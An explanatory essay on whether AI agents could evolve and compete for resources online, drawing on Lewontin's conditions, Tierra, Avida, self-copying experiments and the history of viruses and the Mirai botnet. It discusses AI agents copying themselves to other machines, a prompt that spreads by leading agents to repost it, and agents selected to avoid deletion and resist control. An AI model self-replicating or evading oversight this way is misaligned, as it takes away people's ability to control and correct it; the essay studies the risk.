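# Could AI agents evolve on the internet and compete for resources?

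## What would it take for software on the internet to evolve?

A population evolves by natural selection when some inherited variants leave more copies than others, without anyone choosing among them. Biologists developed this idea for living things, but it doesn't depend on cells or DNA, and people have long wondered whether software could evolve too. Recently, they have asked this about AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that they can take many steps towards completing a task. If an agent could set up copies of itself on other machines, and the copies differed a little, they might form an evolving population on the internet. These agents and people would all draw on the same computing power, money and electricity.

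The best-known case for taking seriously the idea that AI agents could evolve is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. It argues that competition between companies and between militaries will select among AI agents much as nature selects among organisms, and that the surviving agents will tend to be selfish. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), gives the name "evolvable AI" to systems whose parts or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and warns that such systems may appear soon. *The Selfish Machine* (2025), by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, is more sceptical. It accepts Hendrycks's definition of evolution but rejects most of the conclusions he draws from it.

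### Lewontin's three conditions

That definition goes back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Offspring resemble their parents in traits that affect survival and reproduction (heredity). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes these principles and the objections that followed.

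If a thousand copies of a self-copying program run on a thousand servers, and some wait an hour between attempts to copy themselves while others wait a day, the population has variation. It also has heredity if the copies of an hourly program wait an hour too, but not if each new copy picks its waiting time at random. The third condition is that the waiting time affects how many surviving copies a program leaves. The hourly programs would leave more surviving copies on neglected servers, but the daily ones would leave more on servers where an alarm for unusual traffic leads administrators to find and delete the hourly programs. Biologists call the expected number of surviving copies a variant's fitness, which is defined only for a given environment.

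Philosophers have spent decades finding problems with Lewontin's wording, and some of their corrections matter for software. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) summarises the process as change in a population due to variation among its members that is inherited and causes them to reproduce at different rates. The summary refers to rates because the speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. In one of his cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so every day and type B every second day. Both leave exactly two offspring, yet A takes over because it multiplies by 2 per day and B by about 1.41. The variation must also cause the difference in rates, which excludes accidents and traits that spread only because they are copied along with useful ones. For example, a harmless comment in the code of a successful program will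 spread with the program, but selection has not favoured the comment.

Godfrey-Smith also purposely leaves random variation and perfect copying out of the definition. An agent that deliberately rewrites its own instructions can still belong to an evolving population, though natural selection then explains less of the result. Copying is accurate enough if parent and offspring resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from different generations do.

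A trait may not spread even if individuals with it have more offspring and offspring inherit it on average, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Samir Okasha. Suppose that agents with a certain instruction file make more copies than agents without it, and that most of them pass the file on. If the agents that make the most copies leave the file out to save time, the instruction may not spread. So even after observing that successful agents have a trait and that it is usually inherited, someone would still have to check that the copies of the successful agents have it.

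Lewontin's principles also don't define what counts as one population. Copies in ten test clusters that never exchange code or share machines are better seen as ten small populations than as one large one.

### What an agent could pass on

An animal passes on its genes, but the equivalent for an AI agent is less obvious because an agent is made of several parts. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. The scaffold is the program, prompts, memory files and tools that turn a model into an agent.

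The strictest requirement is that an agent can copy itself in full. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on dangerous capabilities, defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. That is a sensible standard for a safety test, but heredity doesn't require copying the whole agent. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour), tools, code and policies among the things that could persist from one agent to the next.

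A model's weights determine most of what it can do, and any change made to them, by further training or by merging two models, is copied along with the file. A large model's weights are hard to move because they fill hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive chips to run.

By contrast, the scaffold's text files, which hold instructions, saved skills and notes, may take up a few kilobytes, and an agent can edit them in ordinary language. Many agents do not hold their own weights and instead send requests to a model on a company's servers. Such an agent could reproduce by copying its text files and finding a working account, without copying the weights. Thousands of agents could then share one model and differ only in their files.

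Text files also let an agent write down what it has learned, so its copies can start with the notes. This inheritance of acquired characteristics is rare in biology and is usually called Lamarckian, after the naturalist who proposed it for animals. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which builds a formal model of how AI agents adapt, treats it as a separate route from selection among existing variants.

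Program code is the oldest candidate. In an AI agent, it includes the loop that calls the model and the routine that copies the agent. Self-copying programs without AI consist entirely of code.

Finally, the unit could be a prompt. A passage of text could lead any agent that reads it to post the same passage where other agents will read it. The agents are then hosts, as cells are for a virus, and the passage can spread and change while the number of agents stays the same.

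To evolve, software needs some part that passes from each copy to the next. Richard Dawkins distinguished germ-line replicators, which can have descendants indefinitely, from somatic ones, such as the genes in a skin cell, whose line dies with the body. Notes that an agent deletes when it finishes a task are somatic in this sense. Rana and Singh point to a recent system, Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. On its own, this is one individual changing over its lifetime. The changes are inherited if new agents start from the revised files, so Rana and Singh think regulators should ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

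### Natural selection, artificial selection and things that are neither

Darwin took the word "selection" from breeders, who practice artificial selection by deciding which variants to copy. In natural selection, nobody makes that decision. Lewontin's conditions do not separate the two, and Godfrey-Smith says that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry grants this but argues that the distinction determines the thing people worry about. Dogs meet all three conditions, and most are friendly because breeders kept aggressive dogs from having puppies. His test is who controls reproduction, by which house cats are only partly domesticated because they mostly choose their own mates. Müller and colleagues draw much the same line for AI between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios.

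The line between artificial and natural selection will not always be sharp. Suppose thousands of people visit a public site and each downloads the agent template that seems to work best. People make each choice, so this is artificial selection, but nobody has decided what the whole population should become. Darwin called the equivalent on farms "unconscious selection".

Copying alone is not evolution of either sort. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a user's help, and if it puts identical copies on a million machines, it still has not evolved. Boudry places computer viruses at the margin of natural selection because, although the most infectious ones survive, they often do not mutate, and a human designed them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who are among the people most worried about evolvable AI, also distinguish copying from evolution. In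 *Reply to Boudry*, they write that the self-copying that AI systems have shown so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", although they think it clears the way for evolution.

Training is not evolution in this sense either. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights to reduce the model's errors, so there is no population and nothing leaves offspring. Some methods do keep a pool of candidate models or prompts and breed from the best, which is artificial selection. The terminology can be confusing, because *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) and much of the work it covers use "evolving" for agents that modify themselves. Like training, *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself, is not evolution in this sense. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, which takes a biologist's point of view, remarks that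 it could cause problems, but "it is not replication".

It is harder to say whether a company replacing its model with a better one counts as evolution. According to Boudry, Hendrycks treats GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors as generations in a lineage, with the market eliminating the failures. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) also holds that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution. They do in a loose sense, but engineers designed GPT-5 and managers chose to release it. GPT-4 did not produce it by making more copies of itself than its rivals did. This is at most artificial selection combined with a great deal of design, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if nobody were choosing the models.

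### How fast a better copier takes over

The basic arithmetic is short. Take two variants that copy themselves without sex, and suppose that in each generation (one round of copying) the first leaves (1 + s) times as many surviving copies as the second. The number s measures its advantage. Write u for the odds, meaning the number of copies of the first variant divided by the number of the second. Each generation multiplies the odds by the same factor, so after t generations

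u(t) = u(0) × (1 + s)^t

and the time needed to get from one level to another is

t = ln(u(t) / u(0)) / ln(1 + s).

Suppose s is 0.1, a 10% advantage, and the better variant starts as 1% of the population. To reach 50%, its odds must grow 99-fold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1. The odds grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so this takes ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. Going from 50% to 99% takes another 48. With a 1% advantage, going from 1% to 50% takes about 460 generations. Most of the time passes while the variant is rare. In an example from the geneticist Nick Barton's lecture notes (Barton 2016), a variant that starts at one in 100,000 with a 1% advantage needs more than a thousand generations to become common.

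Forty-eight generations take two days for a program that copies itself every hour, and 48 years for a product line with one release a year. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters, not the absolute time.

The formula leaves out chance. A new variant begins as a single copy, and one administrator can delete it, however good it is. The formula also assumes that s is constant. A trick for avoiding detection may work well while few programs use it, then fail once it is common enough for somebody to write a filter. In that case, the variant stops spreading before it takes over.

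The formula describes each variant's share of the population, not whether the population is growing. Suppose that each copy of the ordinary variant leaves an average of 0.8 surviving copies per generation, and each copy of the better one leaves 0.88. The advantage is again ten per cent, and after 48 generations the better variant has again risen from 1% to about half. But a population that began with a million copies now has about 44 and is heading for extinction.

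### From copying to competition

An agent copies itself "autonomously" if no person carries out or approves the steps while they happen. It need not have chosen its goal, and a person may well have told it to start. Agents "compete" when what one of them uses leaves less for the others, whether that is processor time, money for renting servers or access to a hijacked machine. Neither word implies that the agents are conscious. Trees compete for light in the same sense.

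Neither implies human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release for the evolvable AI paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far cleverer than itself. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the skill an agent needs depends on what it must do to copy itself. A virus uses a cell's copying machinery, while an agent that has to break into a server and install itself needs real skill.

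AI agents could both evolve on the internet and compete for resources on their own behalf only if six things are true.

1. Agents copy themselves. An agent can set up a working copy on another machine without human help during the process.
2. Copies outnumber losses. On average each copy makes more than one successful copy before somebody removes it or its resources run out.
3. Copies differ heritably. There are differences between them, and their own copies keep those differences.
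4. The differences affect spread. Some variants leave more surviving copies because of what they are, and not by luck.
5. Enough generations pass. The population lasts long enough for small advantages to add up.
6. The winners act for their own persistence. They avoid deletion, gather resources or resist control, because variants that did so left more copies.

Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. The worm with a million identical copies shows copying and growth, but none of the later steps. Dogs have had heritable differences and undergone selection for thousands of years without turning against their owners. The steps do interact, though. A population that loses more copies than it makes will normally die out, but if a variant that can replace its losses appears before the last copy disappears, evolution can supply the missing growth. Hendrycks and Boudry largely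 agree that AI systems vary, inherit traits and undergo selection in some loose sense. They disagree about the last step, and about whether anyone will still control the copying when it matters.

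## What happened when self-copying programs were left to evolve in a computer?

Programs far simpler than AI agents have already gone through the first five of these steps, from copying to many generations of selection, inside simulated computers. The best-known case is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built and described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). In most earlier simulations of evolution, the simulator did the copying and judged success by a measure its author had chosen. Ray wanted programs that copied themselves, so that nobody would have to decide in advance what counted as success.

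### How Tierra worked

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, had room for 60,000 instructions in most of his experiments. He put in a single program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", which he had first written to debug the simulator. All it could do was copy itself:

1. It finds its own beginning and end, which short marker patterns label, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
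2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It splits off the copy, which starts running as a separate program, and then requests another block.

The programs competed for memory and processor time, which Ray compared to space and energy in nature. Tierra ran each program for a short slice of time, then moved on to the next. Equal slices gave short programs an advantage, because they needed fewer instructions to copy themselves. Ray could make the slices proportional to a program's length, which removed that advantage.

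Once the soup was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom and programs that caused errors moved up, so the oldest and most faulty programs tended to be removed first.

Variation came from random errors. Tierra flipped a bit somewhere in the soup about once per 10,000 instructions executed. It also flipped a bit about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor contained a copying error.

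No program could write into another program's block of memory, but any program could read the code there and run it.

### Parasites and shorter programs

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. He traced one kind to a single flipped bit. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. If an error turns 1100 into 1110, the program treats the start of its copying routine as its own end. It then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces an offspring of that length, without the copying routine.

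This offspring cannot reproduce on its own. But when it calls the missing routine, Tierra searches nearby memory for a matching marker and may find one in a neighbour. The parasite then uses the neighbour's code to copy itself, and has an advantage because it is short. The neighbour loses nothing directly, although the two compete for memory and processor time. When parasites became too common, many could not reach a host. Their failed calls counted as errors, so the reaper removed them. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey do.

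Some hosts of 79 instructions were resistant to the 45-instruction parasite, which soon died out when Ray placed it among them. He does not explain how the resistance worked. A parasite of 51 instructions later overcame this resistance. Ray also found what he called hyper-parasites, which were 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the address and length stored in the parasite's processor with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite.

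Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left communities of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then spread through these communities, though they could copy themselves only when a similar program lay next to them in memory. Later, 27-instruction "cheaters" appeared, which sat between two such neighbours and took control of the processor as it passed from one to the other.

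The parasites, defences and cheaters all arose from copying errors and selection, though Ray had made parasitism possible by letting programs read each other's code. Parasites also preserved variety. In a run that Ray started with hosts of 20 different lengths, only the eight shortest lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's.

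The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest program to arise had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Whether programs shrank or grew depended largely on how Ray shared out processor time. When he removed the advantage of being short, program lengths stayed in the 80s until the system had executed hundreds of millions of instructions or more, then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800. When he favoured long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

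### Why ordinary code breaks

Ray avoided the machine code of real computers because he thought it too "brittle" to evolve. Very few possible sequences of instructions make a working program, so a random change to a working program almost always breaks it.

Ray changed two things to get around this. Ordinary instructions often contain numbers, such as the address of a piece of data, and each number in effect makes a different instruction. Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, has only ten basic instructions in some versions, but Ray put the total at about 100 billion once the numbers are included. Tierra has 32 instructions and no built-in numbers, so a random change to an instruction always produces another valid one.

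He also replaced numerical addresses with the marker patterns. In an ordinary program, an instruction might jump to address 2,050. If an error inserts an extra instruction before that address, the code after it shifts and the jump lands in the wrong place. A jump in Tierra goes to the nearest matching pattern, so it still works after the code has moved. This also let parasites find their neighbours' copying routines.

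Ray also used a simulated machine for safety. He feared that programs evolving in real machine code could turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Programs written in Tierra's language were only data to the real computer. He thought the danger might never arise, since real machine code might not support much evolution. In his view, the viruses and worms of his day could copy themselves but were unlikely to evolve.

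### Tierra on a network

Ray next tried to give his programs a larger environment. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995), he set out to trigger a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* (1996) describes a plan for thousands of people to run a networked version of Tierra on their computers, with programs moving freely from one computer to another. The programs would still be confined to Tierra's simulated machines. Ray expected them to become good at navigating the network and thought their most obvious use would be as "autonomous network agents".

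Ray modelled the new version on the origin of many-celled life, an analogy he explains in *Evolution of Complexity*. Each "cell" was a thread, a stream of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes what evolved from a starting program with ten threads, two for reproduction and eight for gathering data about conditions on the network.

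The project got self-copying programs to evolve across a network of real computers, but it did not produce the digital Cambrian explosion. Ray and Hart had designed the division of labour into the starting program, so its presence there does not show that evolution could have produced it.

### Avida and the value of small steps

Tierra's programs only reproduced. In Avida, a later system, programs can also earn processor time by doing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether random errors and selection could build a complicated ability.

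Each population began with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could copy themselves but could not calculate anything. Each new program replaced another, so the population stayed the same size. A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The simplest operation doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match. To perform it, a program had to use NAND, the only logical instruction available, at least five times, with other instructions in the right places.

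EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of another 50, even though more distinct programs arose in those populations on average. In the first 50, EQU had evolved partly from instructions that already performed simpler operations. In the population the team studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do it, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler operations.

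No particular step was essential. The researchers withdrew the rewards for one or two simpler operations at a time, in 36 different combinations, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%). Some steps reduced fitness. In the closely studied population, the change just before EQU appeared had cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that change.

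Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding the intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and I think they are right about biology.

 

The result also implies that random changes are unlikely to give software on the internet an ability that is useful only once it is complete, such as breaking into a server and installing a working copy there.

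Avida also combines natural and artificial selection. The programs copied themselves and nobody picked the winners, but the researchers decided what to reward. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, dropped rewards altogether in experiments with small neural networks (32 hidden neurons) playing video games. Networks that stayed alive longer had more chances to reproduce, through a copying mechanism that the researchers built in. This selection for survival produced networks that avoided finishing the games. In Pong, where a network died if it conceded a point, the population settled on a paddle position from which the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, where clearing the screen ended the game, the networks destroyed every alien but one and dodged its shots.

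### Self-copiers without an ancestor

Tierra and Avida both started from a hand-written program that copied itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started from random bytes. Its soup contained 131,072 strings of 64 bytes, each treated as a program in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions.

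In each round, the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the joined string as one program, and then split it back into two. Some instructions copied bytes from one place to another, so one string could overwrite its partner. The researchers set no goal and gave no rewards.

Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Most of the self-copiers came from programs rewriting themselves and each other. Most takeovers can't have started with a self-copier that happened to be in the starting strings, because only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, while a handwritten self-copier added at the start took over in 22% of runs in that time. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation.

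The team also found self-copiers in simulations of the Z80, a commercial processor. On a grid of 16-byte programs, early self-copiers used a roundabout copying method. Programs that used the chip's own instructions for copying blocks of memory later displaced them. This qualifies Ray's doubts about real machine code, but only for tiny programs in a simulator that limited the harm a stray instruction could do. The simulator redirected any out-of-range address back into the pair's 32 bytes.

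In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no self-copiers arose even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect this length is a large part of the reason. An AI agent that can install itself on a server needs far more code than that, so one is unlikely to emerge from random bytes. The experiment does show that competition for space can begin as soon as something copies itself, without anyone arranging it.

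### Core War with a language model

In Core War, a game from 1984, players write programs called warriors that compete in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some make many copies of themselves, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and revise the warriors. Random changes usually break Redcode programs, and the researchers note that a model's knowledge of code can make the search for better warriors much faster. A separate algorithm scored the warriors on how long they survived and how many opponents they outlasted, and kept the best of each type. This was artificial selection, because the warriors did not control which of them the model revised.

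Warriors that the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of only 1.7% of 294 human-designed warriors. The researchers then ran 1,000 steps of revision and selection against each human warrior separately. Together, the resulting specialists beat 89.1% of the human warriors, but a typical specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of them.

The researchers next set up an arms race in which each new warrior had to face all the previous winners. Over the rounds, the warriors did better against warriors designed by humans that they had not met during evolution, and one beat or tied 84.5% of them. Across 96 separate runs, the evolved warriors also became more alike in how they performed, though not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the way eyes evolved separately in insects and mammals.

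### Why novelty levels off

None of these systems has kept producing new kinds of program indefinitely. After programs in Tierra jumped to lengths of 400 to 800 instructions, Ray did not see communities thrive with substantially longer ones. Two communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray had left the error rate unchanged, so copies of programs that long would often contain an error, and he suspected that the programs could no longer reproduce accurately.

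Other limits came from the worlds themselves. Tierra's memory was uniform, so once programs copied themselves efficiently, they had little left to adapt to except other programs. Avida offered nine rewards, and a program could receive each only once in its life. In Digital Red Queen, change slowed partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of a growing pool. In *Computational Life*, programs could rewrite each other but not the interpreter that ran them. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this limit with earlier work by Nils Barricelli, in which the rules of interaction were part of the system.

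The internet is far more varied than any of these worlds, so novelty might not level off there in the same way. It is also a much harder place for programs to survive. Tierra gave every new program its own simulated processor and stopped other programs from overwriting its memory, and the reaper did not learn to recognise successful programs. On the internet, somebody owns each machine, pays for its electricity and can delete what runs on it.

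Nothing like a general agent appeared either. The hardest task Avida's programs evolved to perform was comparing two 32-bit strings, and more than half of the populations had not evolved this ability after nearly 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

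## Have computer viruses and worms evolved on their own?

Programs that copy themselves have spread between ordinary computers since the early 1980s, while the computers' owners, and later an antivirus industry, have tried to delete them. Unlike the programs in Ray's Tierra, they were not confined to a simulated machine, so malware (malicious software) is a natural experiment on whether software can evolve on a shared network.

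Unlike a worm, a computer virus copies itself into other programs and runs when they do. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) dates the release of Elk Cloner, the first virus to circulate beyond a small group, to 1981. Brain, the first significant virus for MS-DOS computers, followed in January 1986, and within seven years researchers knew of several thousand viruses. In November 1988, the Internet Worm copied itself onto thousands of machines. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011), first presented in 2008, reports that attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone. It argues that malware could evolve by natural selection but had not yet done so.

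Viruses and worms clearly copy themselves, and some leave far more surviving copies than others. It is less clear whether copies differ from their parents in heritable ways that affect how well they spread. That depends on where the differences come from: people write new versions, some programs change their own appearance, and copying sometimes introduces errors.

### New versions and new disguises

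Spafford concluded that viruses do not evolve. He knew of more than a dozen variants of some PC viruses, a few of which differed by only two or three instructions. But he attributed them to people who had edited the code to escape antivirus software or to change the damage the virus did. "Programmers are the only source of change to computer viruses," he wrote. He could imagine a virus that evolved by itself, but thought it would probably be bigger than the operating system it ran on, and so might not run on enough machines to evolve. In 2008, *The Ecology of Malware* (Crandall, Ensafi and colleagues) still described most variants of major worms as trivial edits, such as changing only the date on which the worm did its damage.

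Natural selection can act on variants that people write, because it doesn't require variation to be random. But when people stop editing viruses, no new variants appear, and the existing ones spread unchanged. Spafford expected that existing viruses would keep spreading for many years if everyone stopped writing new ones.

Some viruses do alter themselves. Early antivirus scanners recognised a virus by a characteristic string of bytes, so programmers wrote polymorphic viruses, which encrypt or vary their code differently in each copy. Metamorphic viruses, which came later, rewrite their whole code. Both kinds produce an enormous number of copies that look different but do the same thing. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation" and argue that it can't make some copies reproduce better than others. Once defenders can recognise the virus by its behaviour, they can catch every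 copy.

A polymorphic virus makes a new disguise each time it copies itself. A copy whose disguise happens to fool a scanner survives longer, but its offspring do not inherit that disguise. They inherit only the routine that makes the disguises, which a person wrote.

### Accidents that still spread

Spafford's claim that all change came from programmers soon became outdated. The first macro virus for Microsoft Office appeared in December 1994, and by 1995 macro viruses had infected Windows computers worldwide, according to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*. Macros are small programs that automate tasks in applications such as Word. A macro virus is a set of one or more macros that copies itself from document to document.

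Random changes usually break viruses written in machine code, but macro viruses often keep working after they are changed, as Chess explains in *Mushy Mutating Macros*. Many macro viruses contained several copies of the code that spread them, along with comments and other parts they could lose without harm. Word's macro language could also skip damaged lines, as Bontchev explains in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*.

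Chess knew of more than 70 variants of a virus called NPAD and attributed virtually all of them to simple corruption. About half of NPAD's 100 lines rarely ran, so the virus could still spread when those lines were damaged. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that an error in Microsoft Word also corrupted macro viruses, creating thousands of variants.

Some accidents removed whole parts of a virus. A virus called DZT consisted of two macros, and one of them could spread without the other. Bontchev found that antivirus programs sometimes created this smaller virus. If a machine had both DZT and an older virus, a program that recognised only the older one could delete one of DZT's macros and leave the other working. A bug in another virus, Rapi, made it lose macros in two stages, leaving a smaller form that copied itself reliably. Antivirus researchers called such viruses "devolved", and Virus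 Bulletin's *Macro Viruses* (1999) notes that some could no longer replicate.

Viruses could also gain macros. Many copied their macros by name, so if an innocent macro with the same name had replaced one of theirs, they copied it to other machines instead. Some variants of a virus called Showoff contained a macro that came from Rapi.

Microsoft's software produced one of the largest changes to a virus. *The Macro Virus infestation* describes how someone, probably using a test version of Office 97, opened and saved a document infected with the Wazzu virus. Word automatically translated the virus into the new version's macro language. The translated virus worked, and it spread around the world from that one document.

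Viruses and worms also combined by accident. Many viruses infect program files, and most worms are program files, so a virus can infect a worm on the same computer. When the worm copies itself, it also copies the virus, and its copies do the same. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) reports that the security company Bitdefender found 40,000 of these combinations in a collection of 10 million files. Botezatu expected them to do much more damage than their creators had intended, but *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) says the company seemed to have no evidence that they were worse than the same two infections separately.

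### How far the accidents went

These accidents created differences that copies inherited. At least a few of the differences probably helped the virus survive. A random corruption in a Windows virus called CIH changed code that the virus did not need for copying itself, and most scanners then failed to recognise it. Where people relied on those scanners, the altered virus would have had an advantage over the original, though Iliopoulos and colleagues do not report how far it spread.

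Chess's clearest example of natural selection is a hypothetical virus that displays a silly message every March, which leads people to notice and remove it. On one computer, a harmless macro happens to overwrite the part that displays the message. The silent version then outlasts the original. Chess thought something like this could happen, but expected people to write the most important new macro viruses deliberately.

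The documented accidents damaged or removed parts of a virus, changed its appearance, translated it into another language or combined pieces that people had already written. None of them produced a new ability, whereas Avida's programs did evolve one.

Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that malware has had enough time to do the same but hasn't. They cite a laboratory population of bacteria that evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and say that computer viruses could go through that many in weeks at most. This is optimistic, because fitting 31,500 generations into three weeks would require a new generation every minute. Antonakakis, April and colleagues report in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that the Blaster worm doubled its numbers every nine minutes at first. If each doubling counts as a generation, Blaster would have needed more than six months even if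 it had never run short of new machines and slowed down, but malware has had decades to evolve.

The lack of useful changes was a more serious limit. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that a population evolves best when between 10% and 40% of mutations do no harm, but the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of a program. Macro viruses tolerated far more, but mostly because the changes damaged parts that did not matter. As of 2008, the researchers knew of only "a hint" of malware that evolved by itself and some failed attempts to make it.

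### Rival malware and the Mirai botnet

Malware has competed for machines even though people designed it. Creeper, possibly the first worm, appeared in the early 1970s, and somebody soon released another worm, Reaper, to remove it. Later, the DenZuk virus overwrote copies of the Brain virus, and the Welchia worm attacked the Blaster worm.

Crandall and colleagues looked for competition in two years of records from a honeypot, a decoy computer that logs attempts to attack it. They divided the attacking addresses into 1,453 blocks and noted which of eight types of malware had appeared in each. Similar types appeared in the same block less often than they would have if each had arrived independently, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The researchers inferred the type of malware from the kind of connection it tried to make, so the categories were rough.

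Most of the effect came from Blaster and a group of malware that used a different flaw in Windows. Blaster made infected computers restart repeatedly. One possible explanation is that people who controlled hijacked computers fixed the flaw that let Blaster in, to keep the computers running and avoid attention. Another is that the restarts drove administrators to secure their networks against both Blaster and the other group. In that case, Crandall and colleagues suggest, the malware was competing for administrators' patience.

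Competition was easier to see in Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices controlled as a group) that appeared on 1 August 2016. It took over cameras, video recorders and home routers, which its operators used to overwhelm websites with traffic. Antonakakis and colleagues, who tracked it for seven months, estimate that it infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. In September, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 devices.

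Mirai's source code became public on 30 September 2016, and rival versions soon appeared. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 samples and traced them to 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. This suggests that several operators were involved, although the researchers could not conclusively match each group to a different operator. Based on records from a large American internet provider, the original botnet appears to have been the biggest in early October, then lost ground to two newer ones by mid-October.

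The published code also shut down competing malware, including other versions of Mirai, on the devices it infected. Rivals could not use a camera that one botnet had infected, at least until the camera restarted, which removed the infection. In late November, a version that could infect more types of router briefly pushed the total to 600,000 devices. Deutsche Telekom soon repaired its routers, which probably explains much of the decline to about 100,000 infected devices by the end of February.

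People made the changes between versions, and many were small. Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* found that seven versions released by one person in 2018 differed little from the original Mirai. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Fortinet had traced four later botnets, called Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni, to a single author.

Mirai's design also prevented accidental changes from accumulating. An infected device searched for other vulnerable devices and reported them to a server, and a separate program then installed Mirai on them. Because the new copy did not come from the infected device, other devices would not inherit an error in that device's code.

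Mirai did meet Lewontin's conditions if we treat each version as a variant. The versions differed, new infections carried the code of the version that produced them, and some versions captured more devices than others. No single person decided which versions would spread most. But if all the operators had stopped working, the existing versions would have kept competing for a while, though no new ones would have appeared.

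### Is the record of malware reassuring?

In a reply to a reader of his essay on AI and natural selection, Boudry calls computer viruses and worms "a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". He argues that they have had billions of machines to attack and have been "constantly mutating", yet have not taken over the internet. He accepts that some AI that has escaped human control might steal processing time and hide, but he expects a permanent arms race with the security industry that neither side would win.

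Malware's history does support his view that copying doesn't lead to unlimited growth. People have a reason to remove software that spreads on their computers, and even Mirai, which spread very quickly, lost most of its devices within months.

Malware's failure to take over is weaker evidence about evolution. Most mutations in malware were new disguises or human edits, and Boudry himself wrote in his essay that viruses often do not mutate. If malware has barely evolved, we can learn little from its failure about software that could evolve.

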